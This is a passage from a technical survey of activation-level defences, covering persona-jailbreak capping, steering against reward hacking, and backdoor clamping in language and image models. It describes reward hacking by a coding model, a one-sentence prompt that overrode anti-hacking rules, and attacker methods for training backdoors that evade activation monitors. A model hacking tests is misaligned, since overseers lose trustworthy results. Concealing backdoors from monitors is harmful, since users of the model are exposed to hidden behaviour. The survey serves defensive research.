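A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with heavier tails has a higher one. Kurtosis is extremely sensitive to single outliers because it uses the fourth power of each value's deviation from the mean. If 4,095 channels have a standard deviation of 1 and one more channel has a value of 2,000, the kurtosis is about 4,090.

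Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, calculated kurtosis across the channels of each token. Their kurtosis values therefore show whether a few channels dominate, but not how heavy one channel's tail is over many inputs, which is what matters for fitting that channel's bound.

Kaul and colleagues trace many of the outliers to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights in training. GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the usual choice, had a kurtosis of 140, while those trained with plain gradient descent had about 3. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which seems to let a few channels grow far beyond the others. Their own optimiser rotates the gradients before adjusting the steps, so that it doesn't favour any channel. They also add 1 to the denominator of softmax, so an attention head can give little weight to every token when none is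 relevant.

Together, the changes lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%, without making the model worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed massive activations through design changes without harming language modelling. Per-neuron bounds should suit models trained in these ways much better. These design changes do not help a defender who has downloaded an ordinary Llama or Mistral model, which already depends on its outliers.

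### Reliable concept signals in the tail

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but other high activations carry a lot. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts such as "joy" or "car". A token's score for a concept is the dot product of its activations with the concept vector.

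Most token scores were poor evidence that a concept was present. In OpenSurfaces, a set of pictures with labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens that did not, even in the best layers. But most pictures containing a concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compared only the highest score with a threshold. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, F1 was 0.83 with the highest score and 0.67 with the average over all tokens. Asking the model directly whether the concept was present gave 0.69.

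Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens. Lowering the threshold brought in more real cases but also more noise.

The researchers explain the long tail with a simplified attention head that looks for a concept and writes more of the same concept into each token. Token i's score s_i becomes

s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

where λ is the head's strength and α_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j. The attention is a softmax of γ s_i s_j, with γ setting how sharply it concentrates, so high-scoring tokens attend mostly to one another. Suppose 98 tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. After one layer the scores are about 0.02, 1.08 and 2.36. The gap between the top two has grown by 28%, and the gap below them by only 7%. Repeated over several layers, this pulls a few tokens away from the rest.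 If it continued long enough, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences between the high scores would disappear.

A defender who clips the top 10% of a concept's activations could remove the model's most useful evidence. ReAct clipped about that share of an image classifier's activations with a modest loss of accuracy, but a language model's later layers may depend on those values. It is safer to find a direction linked to the unwanted behaviour and limit activations only along it.

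### Activation capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the persona a chat model adopts. Training gives such models a default persona, the helpful Assistant, but users can get them to adopt others. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, work by assigning a persona that would comply with harmful requests.

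To find the direction, the researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt. That gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether the answers really played the role, and the researchers discarded roles with too few convincing answers. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers in the default persona. The Assistant Axis is

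average activation as the Assistant − average of the fully role-playing vectors

with a separate axis for each layer. A high projection means the model is close to its default persona. Technical questions and requests for edits kept the projection high. It fell in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions that pressed the model about its own nature, even when nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

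Activation capping changes a layer's activations h to

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the operation adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. Despite its name, the cap is therefore a lower limit, which stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant. There is no upper limit.

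If there are only two channels, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the cap in this example changes h to (6.2, 1.6). It alters both channels a little and leaves the component of h orthogonal to v unchanged. A massive activation changes only in proportion to v's small component in that channel, whereas a per-neuron clip could remove it.

Lu and colleagues set τ from the projections of 912,000 sampled responses, both as the Assistant and in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the Assistant's average projection is also near the 25th percentile. This is surprising because the axis points towards the Assistant and most of the samples came from role-play, which should put the Assistant's average near the top. Counting percentiles from the Assistant's end would explain the discrepancy. The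 counting direction is worth checking before repeating the method, because the two readings give very different thresholds.

Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The safety test used 1,100 combinations of a persona-based jailbreak and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Without capping, the three models studied gave harmful answers to these combinations 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone.

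Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Performance held up on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings improved it slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same scores, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

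None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, the legitimate uses most likely to suffer. Requests for a particular author's voice, for example, also lowered the projection. Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to danger. When the researchers gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, the "demon" role produced more harmful answers than the "angel" role, but a limit on this one projection treats the two alike because they lay about equally far from the Assistant.

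### Caps and floors against reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Meek, Cox and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, 2026) tried to prevent reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B by changing its activations at layer 35 while it reasoned.

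The researchers started with 24 recorded attempts at programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. A language model labelled the passages in which Qwen planned a hack and those in which it declined to. Within each attempt, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the other passages from that of the labelled ones. This gave a hacking direction and a declining direction. They scaled each to length 1 and took the difference between them as the direction u.

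For a direction v of length 1 and a token with activations h, the projection is p = v · h. The study compares three operations:

- addition: h + s v, which changes p to p + s
- cap: h − max(0, p − τ) v, which changes p to min(p, τ)
- floor: h + max(0, τ − p) v, which changes p to max(p, τ)

The floor is algebraically the same as the formula that Lu and colleagues call a cap. With a threshold of −8 for the cap and the floor, and s = −6 for addition, the operations have these effects:

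| Original projection | Cap | Floor | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | 4 | −2 |
| −2 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
| −10 | −10 | −8 | −16 |

A cap makes the largest changes to tokens furthest in the hacking direction and none to those already below the threshold, whereas adding a fixed vector shifts every token equally. Meek and colleagues expected the cap to suit the problem better because projections along u seemed to peak briefly just before a hack rather than rise steadily. They also expected it to disturb the model less overall.

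Besides u, they tested a direction found by optimisation, which makes promises of honest work more likely and plans to hack less likely. A third, the rule direction, points towards passages in which the model cites a written list of rules against reward hacking. The test set had 30 tasks, each attempted twice. The table gives the percentage of attempts that hacked the faulty tests or submitted an honest solution to them, and the percentage that solved the original tasks with correct tests.

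| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| u, cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| u, cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| u, adding −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Optimised, cap at −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Optimised, adding 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Rule direction, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Rule direction, adding 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 2 | 78 | 77 |

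Caps nearly eliminated hacking, but adding a fixed vector did at least as well and is simpler. Floors were clearly weaker, and lower thresholds of 5 and 10 still left hacking at 22% and 20%. With 60 attempts per setting, the 90% confidence interval for the undefended solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

Moving away from u also moves the model towards activations typical of finishing a task, so part of the rise in honest submissions may come from a greater tendency to submit anything.

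To compare how strongly the methods disturb the model, the researchers measured each change δ by

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ describes how the unaltered activations vary together. A shift counts for more in a direction where activations normally vary little. Averaged over all tokens, with untouched tokens counted as zero, this measures an intervention's size. Meek and colleagues conclude that their dynamic interventions change activations less than uniform addition does. That is a real advantage if large shifts eventually harm the model, but the solve rates show no such harm from addition.

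The thresholds did not carry over to written questions that a model can answer by gaming the stated criteria. The projections had a different distribution on these questions, and the researchers needed 91 examples to choose new settings. On the remaining 309 questions, the undefended model gamed the criteria 42% of the time, and 4% of its answers were degenerate. With directions re-optimised for these questions, the strongest cap lowered the rate of gaming to 18%, with 8% of answers degenerate, while addition lowered it to 6%, with 11% degenerate.

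On the programming tasks, putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as the caps. Meek and colleagues argue that a prompt is easier to undo. Most of the prompt's benefit disappeared when the user's message included one sentence saying that any rule preventing the tests from passing did not apply. They tried this only with the prompt, so it is not known whether a cap would be harder to undo.

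### Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

One direction may not be enough for a backdoor, which can raise some signals and suppress others. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked for the signals involved with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations r as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

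z = σ(W_enc(r − b))

r̂ = W_dec z + b

Here σ sets most features to zero, and W_enc, W_dec and b are constants learned in training. Each column of W_dec gives the direction of one feature in the original activations. Ideally, a feature stands for a single concept, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT had 131,000 features.

The researchers compared a clean and a backdoored version of this model on news articles with and without the trigger. Four features show the different patterns:

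| Type of feature | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An upper bound could limit interaction and mixed features, but it could not restore suppressed features. In attacks that changed the labels of poisoned texts, interaction features were the most common type, at 47.0% of the most important features. In clean-label attacks, mixed features were the most common, at 45.9%. Mixed features are also used for ordinary text, so they resemble the hybrid neurons that made pruning fail in image classifiers.

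### Ranking features without knowing the trigger

A defender has no such comparison and must find the suspicious features from activations alone. Zeng and colleagues use a small set of clean texts and the texts that need protection, some of which may contain a trigger. Each feature i gets the score

|mean on protected texts − mean on clean texts| / (standard deviation on clean texts + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. The defence selects the k features with the highest scores, without using the trigger or the target class.

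The score depends on how many of the protected texts contain the trigger. For a feature like the interaction feature above, with a clean standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 27 if every protected text contains the trigger but only 0.27 if one in a hundred does. A feature that reflects an ordinary difference in subject between the two sets of texts could then easily score higher than the backdoor feature. The score would probably also miss the weight-modified feature, which is almost as high on clean text as on triggered text.

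Clamping then replaces each selected feature with its value in a reference model. To avoid passing on the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, the method adds back the part of r that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The result simplifies to

r + Σ (z_i,ref − z_i) d_i

where the sum covers the selected features and d_i is the direction of feature i. Clamping the interaction feature from 14.1 to 0.5 subtracts 13.6 times its direction and changes nothing else.

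Base Clamp takes its reference values from the pretrained base model, while CC Clamp takes them from a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The tests covered 54 combinations of three language models, three datasets, three triggers and two kinds of labelling. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Gemma-2-9B-IT. On LLM-LAT, which tests safety behaviour, at least 73.8% of attacks worked before clamping.

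| Trigger and labels | AG News, no defence | AG News, Base | AG News, CC | LLM-LAT, Base | LLM-LAT, CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, changed | 100.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Phrase, changed | 100.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Style, changed | 98.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Rare word, correct | 97.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| Phrase, correct | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| Style, correct | 94.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

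For the rare word on AG News, Base Clamp cut attack success from 100% to 1.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.2%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were broadly similar. Across all 54 combinations, the highest remaining attack success rate was 28.2% with Base Clamp and 15.4% with CC Clamp.

The four other defences in the study did much worse on at least one kind of attack. In Llama, BEEAR lowered average attack success to 17.3% when the attacker had changed the labels but left it around 90% when the labels were correct. With RepGuard, the average was 91.7% for changed labels and 30.6% for correct ones. With either clamp, attack success averaged below 10% for both kinds of attack.

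These figures are probably better than a real defender would achieve. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest success rate they could reach with minimal loss of clean accuracy. Choosing the clamp setting that gives this rate requires measuring attack success on triggered texts, which a defender does not have. The researchers present clamping mainly as a test of which features cause the backdoor, and say it isn't yet an optimised defence.

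Clamping also needs an autoencoder with useful features. Features that never become active cannot reveal or correct anything. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many of these dead features to channels with a large, nearly constant value at every token, unlike massive activations, which affect only a few tokens. If such a channel is always near 1,000, a feature that gives it a weight of −0.01 starts about 10 below zero, and ordinary variation may never raise it above zero.

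The same autoencoder design had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of its features were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation first reduced the share of dead features on AlphaFold3 at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features for every language model they tried, so dead features are mainly an obstacle to clamping in vision or biology models.

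### What a clean reference model assumes

CC Clamp requires a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. A defender who has one could normally use it instead of the suspect model. In the AG News test, the clean Gemma model was 93.3% accurate, and the backdoored one reached 92.6% to 94.0% with CC Clamp, so repairing it gave little or no improvement over using the clean model. The repair would make sense only if the suspect model could do something that the clean one could not. CC Clamp is more useful as a measure of how well clamping can work with a nearly ideal reference.

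Base Clamp is more practical, since many pretrained models are public. But the defender has to know which base model the suspect model came from, have a genuine copy, and trust whoever trained it. If the base model already contained the backdoor, it would respond to the trigger too, and clamping could copy the attacker's values back into the suspect model.

Even a genuine base model shows only what was normal before fine-tuning, so resetting a feature to match it can also undo something that fine-tuning taught on purpose. Using the base model as the reference instead of a clean fine-tuned model had little effect on AG News, but on LLM-LAT it raised the success rate of the clean-label rare-word attack on Gemma from 1.6% to 24.0%. One likely reason is that the base model has not learned the safety behaviour that the clamp is supposed to restore.

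## Backdoors trained to keep activations in the normal range

Clipping, shifting and clamping all depend on the trigger making some activation or feature unusual. An attacker who trains the network can work against this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = usual loss on clean and triggered images + β × (how unusual the triggered activations are)

A larger β puts more weight on keeping activations ordinary-looking, and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The supplier of a finished model can train it this way, but someone who only adds poisoned images to another party's training set cannot, because they do not control the loss.

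The papers on MMAC and MMDF, UNIT, BadActs and BNA each include a test against an attack of this kind. In every case, the researchers who designed the defence also chose and ran the attack.

### Many small shifts

A trigger can have a large combined effect even when each neuron is bounded, because small shifts in many neurons add up. Suppose all neurons have the same weight in the target logit, and measure each activation in standard deviations from its clean mean. A trigger that pushes one neuron ten deviations out adds 10 units to the logit, and a bound at three deviations cuts this to 3. A trigger that shifts a hundred neurons by half a deviation each adds 50 units. If activations are Gaussian, bounds at three deviations remove only about 0.2 units of this on average, because few of the shifted activations exceed them.

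To halve those 50 units, the defender would have to set the bounds a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, which would clip 40% of clean values. Counting out-of-range neurons, as the BadActs detector does, hardly helps either. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the share of Gaussian values outside three standard deviations from 0.27% to 0.64%, so the expected number of out-of-range neurons among the hundred rises from about 0.3 to 0.6.

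The table compares two of the ways the attacker's penalty can measure how unusual the activations are: the total excess over the bounds and the sum of squared shifts.

| Trigger | Effect without bounds | Effect with bounds | Excess over bounds | Squared shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, ten deviations | 10 | 3 | 7 | 100 |
| A hundred neurons, half a deviation each | 50 | about 49.8 | about 0.2 | 25 |

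Both penalties are lower for the second trigger, although its effect is five times as large. Small shifts add almost nothing to the excess penalty. They do add to the squared penalty, but when a total effect T is spread evenly over n neurons, the sum is only T²/n. Spreading 50 units over 10,000 neurons instead of 100 lowers the squared penalty from 25 to 0.25.

A real attacker cannot choose the shifts this freely, because the earlier layers have to produce them from the trigger and the network still has to classify clean images correctly. The faint chessboard trigger got past MMBM, which suggests that even ordinary training can produce something like the second pattern.

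### Training through MMAC's bounds

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker full control of the training, knowledge of the defence, and even the defender's own clean images. The attacker alternates between fitting bounds on those images and training the network with the bounds in place. The training loss is

average cross-entropy of the clipped network + β × average of max(0, a − z)

where a is an activation on a triggered image and z is the bound for that neuron. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the trigger was a 3 × 3 patch. The training set included a triggered copy of every image outside the target class. All figures are percentages.

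| β | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03 | 100.00 | 2.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.68 | 100.00 | 15.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 82.33 | 100.00 | 39.40 | 5.57 |
| 10 | 77.77 | 100.00 | 53.08 | 2.28 |

With the strongest penalty, more than half of the attacks got past MMAC, but the network became much less accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that such low accuracy would itself suggest a failed backdoor. This argument holds for CIFAR-10, where the expected accuracy of a ResNet-18 is public, but someone who buys a model for a private task may have nothing to compare it with.

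The setting β = 1 is also more worrying than the last row. About one attack in six succeeded against MMAC, and the network's accuracy was less than three percentage points below the 91.41% of an ordinary clean network, a gap that few buyers would reject a model over.

MMDF held up much better because it measures how far clipping reduces the margin. If no triggered activation exceeded the defender's bounds, the original and clipped networks would give identical outputs, and MMDF would have no difference to detect. The attack evidently never kept all triggered activations within those bounds. At β = 10, about half of the triggered images were still classified as the target class after clipping, but most of them must have lost enough margin for MMDF to flag them.

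The defender fits new bounds after the attacker has finished, and these can differ from the bounds used in training. That may be why clipping still had an effect. The attacker's loss has no term for the change in margin, so the test targeted MMDF less directly than MMAC. MMDF's rate was lower at β = 10 than at β = 5, so chance differences between networks may matter as much as the penalty.

### UNIT and a nearly closed gap

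Cheng and colleagues instead penalised the squared differences between each image's activations with and without the trigger, summed over all layers. The penalty's weight, α, plays the same role as β above. They also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a patch as the trigger.

| α | Squared gap | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1108 | 94.84% | 1.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.0433 | 94.25% | 0.84% |
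| 1 | 0.0137 | 94.13% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 93.77% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 93.42% | 0.90% |

The gap shrank 74-fold and the attacker lost only 1.42 percentage points of accuracy, but UNIT worked as well as before. Cheng and colleagues explain that the triggered activations were still slightly higher than clean ones, so UNIT could clip them.

Their other two adaptive attacks change the training data instead of the loss, so they suit an attacker with less control. In the first, the patch is meant to work only on images from one class. The attacker adds patched images from the other classes with their correct labels, which forces the network to combine the trigger with ordinary features of the chosen class. The patch made the network classify about 98% of images from the chosen class as the target class, but only 2% to 3% of images from the other classes. With UNIT, the success rate for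 the chosen class was between 0% and 4.40% across five pairs of classes.

The second attack used a yellow flower as the trigger and added correctly labelled images with a noisy version of the flower. These images were meant to make the network recognise the flower as a whole, perhaps with the same neurons it uses for ordinary objects. At all but the lowest noise level, the noisy flower triggered the backdoor at most 6.84% of the time, while the exact flower always did. UNIT reduced the exact flower's success rate to between 0.86% and 1.06%.

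### Why the penalty hurt MMAC but not UNIT

The two results cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attackers trained their networks differently. MMAC's attacker trained with clipping in place, so a backdoor that failed within the bounds raised the training loss. UNIT's attacker trained without bounds, and the loss did not reward backdoors that could survive them. Sigmoid and tanh networks in UNIT's tests learned backdoors even though their activations had fixed limits, so an attacker who trains with bounds in place is a serious threat.

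UNIT's attacker also reduced a penalty that Cheng and colleagues describe as a mean squared error, which can be small even when a few neurons' activations differ greatly. An early layer of this network has 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 activations. If their average squared gap is 0.0015, the squared gaps total 98, and a single activation that differs by 9.9 could account for all of that.

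The gap also depends on the scale of the activations. In a plain ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 8.6 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 8.6 leaves the output unchanged. Doing this throughout a layer makes every gap 8.6 times smaller and every squared gap 74 times smaller, which is enough to account for the whole reported fall. The triggered activations would still lie the same number of clean standard deviations from the mean, and UNIT's initial bounds are measured in clean standard deviations. The paper does not give the gap in standard deviations, so it is unclear how much of the fall made the trigger harder to clip.

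UNIT's attacker faces a further difficulty because the penalty pulls the activations of a triggered dog image towards those of the same image without the trigger, while the backdoor has to make the network classify it as, say, a frog. The two aims conflict most in the last hidden layer, where the activations have to produce different answers. The penalty also does not exploit a weakness of upper bounds. Because they have to let real frog images through, they cannot stop a triggered dog image whose activations look like those of an ordinary frog image.

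Both groups used patches, which are among the easiest triggers to clip, and neither combined its penalty with a trigger that covers the whole image. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on a single source class without any penalty. With MMAC in place, 2.78% of these attacks succeeded with the patch, 16.42% with the blended patch and 57.96% with the chessboard. UNIT's good result against a single-class patch may therefore be due as much to the choice of trigger as to UNIT.

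The adaptive attacks tested against UNIT succeeded less often than some attacks not designed against it. With UNIT in place, Narcissus succeeded 38% of the time and COMBAT 49%, so a success rate near 1% is far below the worst case.

### BadActs with four text triggers

Yi and colleagues tested four backdoors, using more than one kind of trigger, in BERT models trained on the SST-2 film reviews. To each they applied a penalty from earlier work on images that pulls triggered activations towards the clean distribution. The table gives percentage accuracy after BadActs clips the activations.

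| Trigger | Source accuracy, no penalty | Source accuracy, with penalty | Clean accuracy, no penalty | Clean accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 81.14 | 75.00 | 86.16 | 85.12 |
| Fixed sentence | 68.75 | 67.32 | 83.31 | 83.53 |
| Bible style | 46.27 | 38.38 | 83.80 | 82.81 |
| Syntax | 57.24 | 43.64 | 81.88 | 77.32 |

Yi and colleagues call the drop moderate and conclude that BadActs resists such attacks. The drop is small for the fixed sentence but reaches 13.60 percentage points for the syntax trigger. With two classes, each point of source accuracy lost adds a point to the attack success rate. That rate rises from 42.76% to 56.36% for the syntax attack and from 53.73% to 61.62% for the style attack, so two of the four attacks succeed more than half the time.

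The figures without the penalty match those for the purifier used alone, so the test does not show how well the NAS detector would perform on penalised models. The table also gives no accuracy for the penalised models before clipping, so the drop in clean accuracy for the syntax trigger could mean that the penalty damaged the model, which would be a disadvantage for the attacker, or that the fitted intervals suited the model less well.

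Yi and colleagues examined why BadActs still worked and found that the penalty had greatly reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean texts, but some neurons remained far from their clean values. Such outliers can be lost in an average, and the finding is evidence that the same thing could have happened in UNIT's test. It also suggests that the hundred-neuron pattern is hard to reach by penalising an overall distance, even though the pattern would score well on that measure.

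### BNA and an attack on the distance it measures

BNA is less vulnerable to many small activation shifts, because it can cancel them if the reconstructed trigger moves the same neurons by the right amounts.

Li and colleagues tested BNA on CIFAR-10 against a 2021 attack by Doan, Lao and Li. The attack trains the network to reduce a distance between clean and triggered activations similar to the one BNA minimises. BNA lowered attack success from 99.78% to 0.72% and raised source accuracy to 84.96%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.62% to 89.06%, a larger loss than with most of the ordinary triggers.

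This attack probably did not make the activations look normal. The total variation distance between clean and triggered activations was 8,067 before BNA's correction and 2,789 after it, on the paper's unnormalised scale. For six ordinary attacks, Li and colleagues report distances between 7,238 and 12,482 in the last hidden layer. The same triggers produced distances of only 376 to 1,240 in clean networks. The comparison is rough because 8,067 is an average over all neurons, but the supposedly stealthy attack falls within the range of the ordinary ones. BNA's success against it is therefore little evidence that BNA would stop an attack that does keep triggered activations close to clean ones.

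Such an attack would also have to change the average of some activations in the last hidden layer, because the logits are weighted sums of those activations and the average target logit cannot rise otherwise. BNA compares triggered images with clean images of their source classes, which should reveal this change even if every value would be normal for the target class. Attacks on the search for the trigger, such as GRASP and BELT, are probably a greater danger to BNA.

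### Grond: spreading the backdoor through the weights

Hiding a backdoor from one kind of defence may leave it exposed to another. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Some attacks hide the trigger in the image, and others make triggered and clean images produce similar hidden-layer activations. Nearly all 12 still left a few neurons that mattered far more to the backdoor than the rest, and defences that prune or retrain the network could target those neurons to weaken the backdoor. This agrees with what Yi and colleagues saw in BERT.

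Xu and Koffas also note that triggers invisible in the image can stand out more in the hidden layers than visible ones. They suspect that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs more influential features to succeed. The chessboard trigger is at least a partial exception, since it is too faint to see and raises activations only slightly.

Their own attack, Grond, uses a faint pattern as its trigger and limits how prominent any neuron can become during training, so that the backdoor spreads across the network. The attacker has to control training. On CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a 200-class part of ImageNet, Grond did better than the 12 other attacks against four pruning and five fine-tuning defences. It also resisted five methods for detecting a backdoored model, two for detecting triggered inputs, and one that works during training. Adding its training step to other attacks made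 the backdoors from most of them harder to remove by pruning or fine-tuning.

None of the 17 defences clips activations, so Grond's results do not cover MMAC, UNIT or any similar method. These methods may work poorly against Grond. Grond chooses which neurons to restrain by measuring how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, and a channel that amplifies less should also produce smaller triggered activations. The result could resemble the hundred-neuron trigger. But a backdoor that involves many neurons can still push each of them past a tight bound, and only an experiment can show how often that happens.

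BNA might seem better suited to a spread-out backdoor, but Grond also resisted *Neural Cleanse*, one of the detectors that BNA's experiments relied on.

DFBA, an earlier attack that Xu and Koffas describe, is at the other extreme. It edits the weights directly to build a path through the network using one neuron in each layer. If those neurons are almost inactive on clean images, fitted bounds would be close to zero and would block the path, so this should be one of the easier backdoors to stop by clipping.

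### Backdoors that wake up after fine-tuning

An attacker can also avoid unusual activations by making the backdoor inactive when the defender is likely to look for it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, study image encoders, pretrained networks that users fine-tune for their own tasks. The attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder, suppresses it before release, and relies on the user's ordinary fine-tuning to revive it. The user's data and training are clean, but the attacker has to know roughly what the task will be and have some similar images.

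The suppression step penalises the target class's margin on triggered images until another class leads by at least 2 logits. This reverses the large target-class margin that MMBM, MMAC and the MM-BD detector rely on, at least for the attacker's own trigger. Bounds fitted to the released encoder would also be wrong for the fine-tuned network, because fine-tuning changes both the clean activations and the trigger's effect on them.

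Attack success rose by an average of 57 percentage points from the released to the fine-tuned models, and the highest rate was 97%. In one test, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 with one set of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned it on another. The attack then succeeded 94.11% of the time, compared with 25.31% for the best earlier attack of the same kind. These rates include images that already belonged to the target class. Among images from other classes, the trigger moved 87.46% into the target class, compared with 17.93% for the earlier attack.

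The stricter count matters more when there are few classes. On two-class tissue images from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data, the attack on a ResNet-50 had a success rate of 91.94% by the usual count and 71.81% by the stricter one.

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences that do not clip activations, including Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. Six either could not reliably remove the backdoor without seriously damaging the model or failed once the user had fine-tuned it. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected the backdoor and repaired the model, but it works only on CLIP models.

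Clipping might work better against this attack than against Grond if the defender fits the bounds after fine-tuning. The attack's loss limits the target class's margin before release but does not penalise hidden activations, so the revived trigger may still produce large ones. However, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and MMBM and MMAC were least effective against triggers of this kind.
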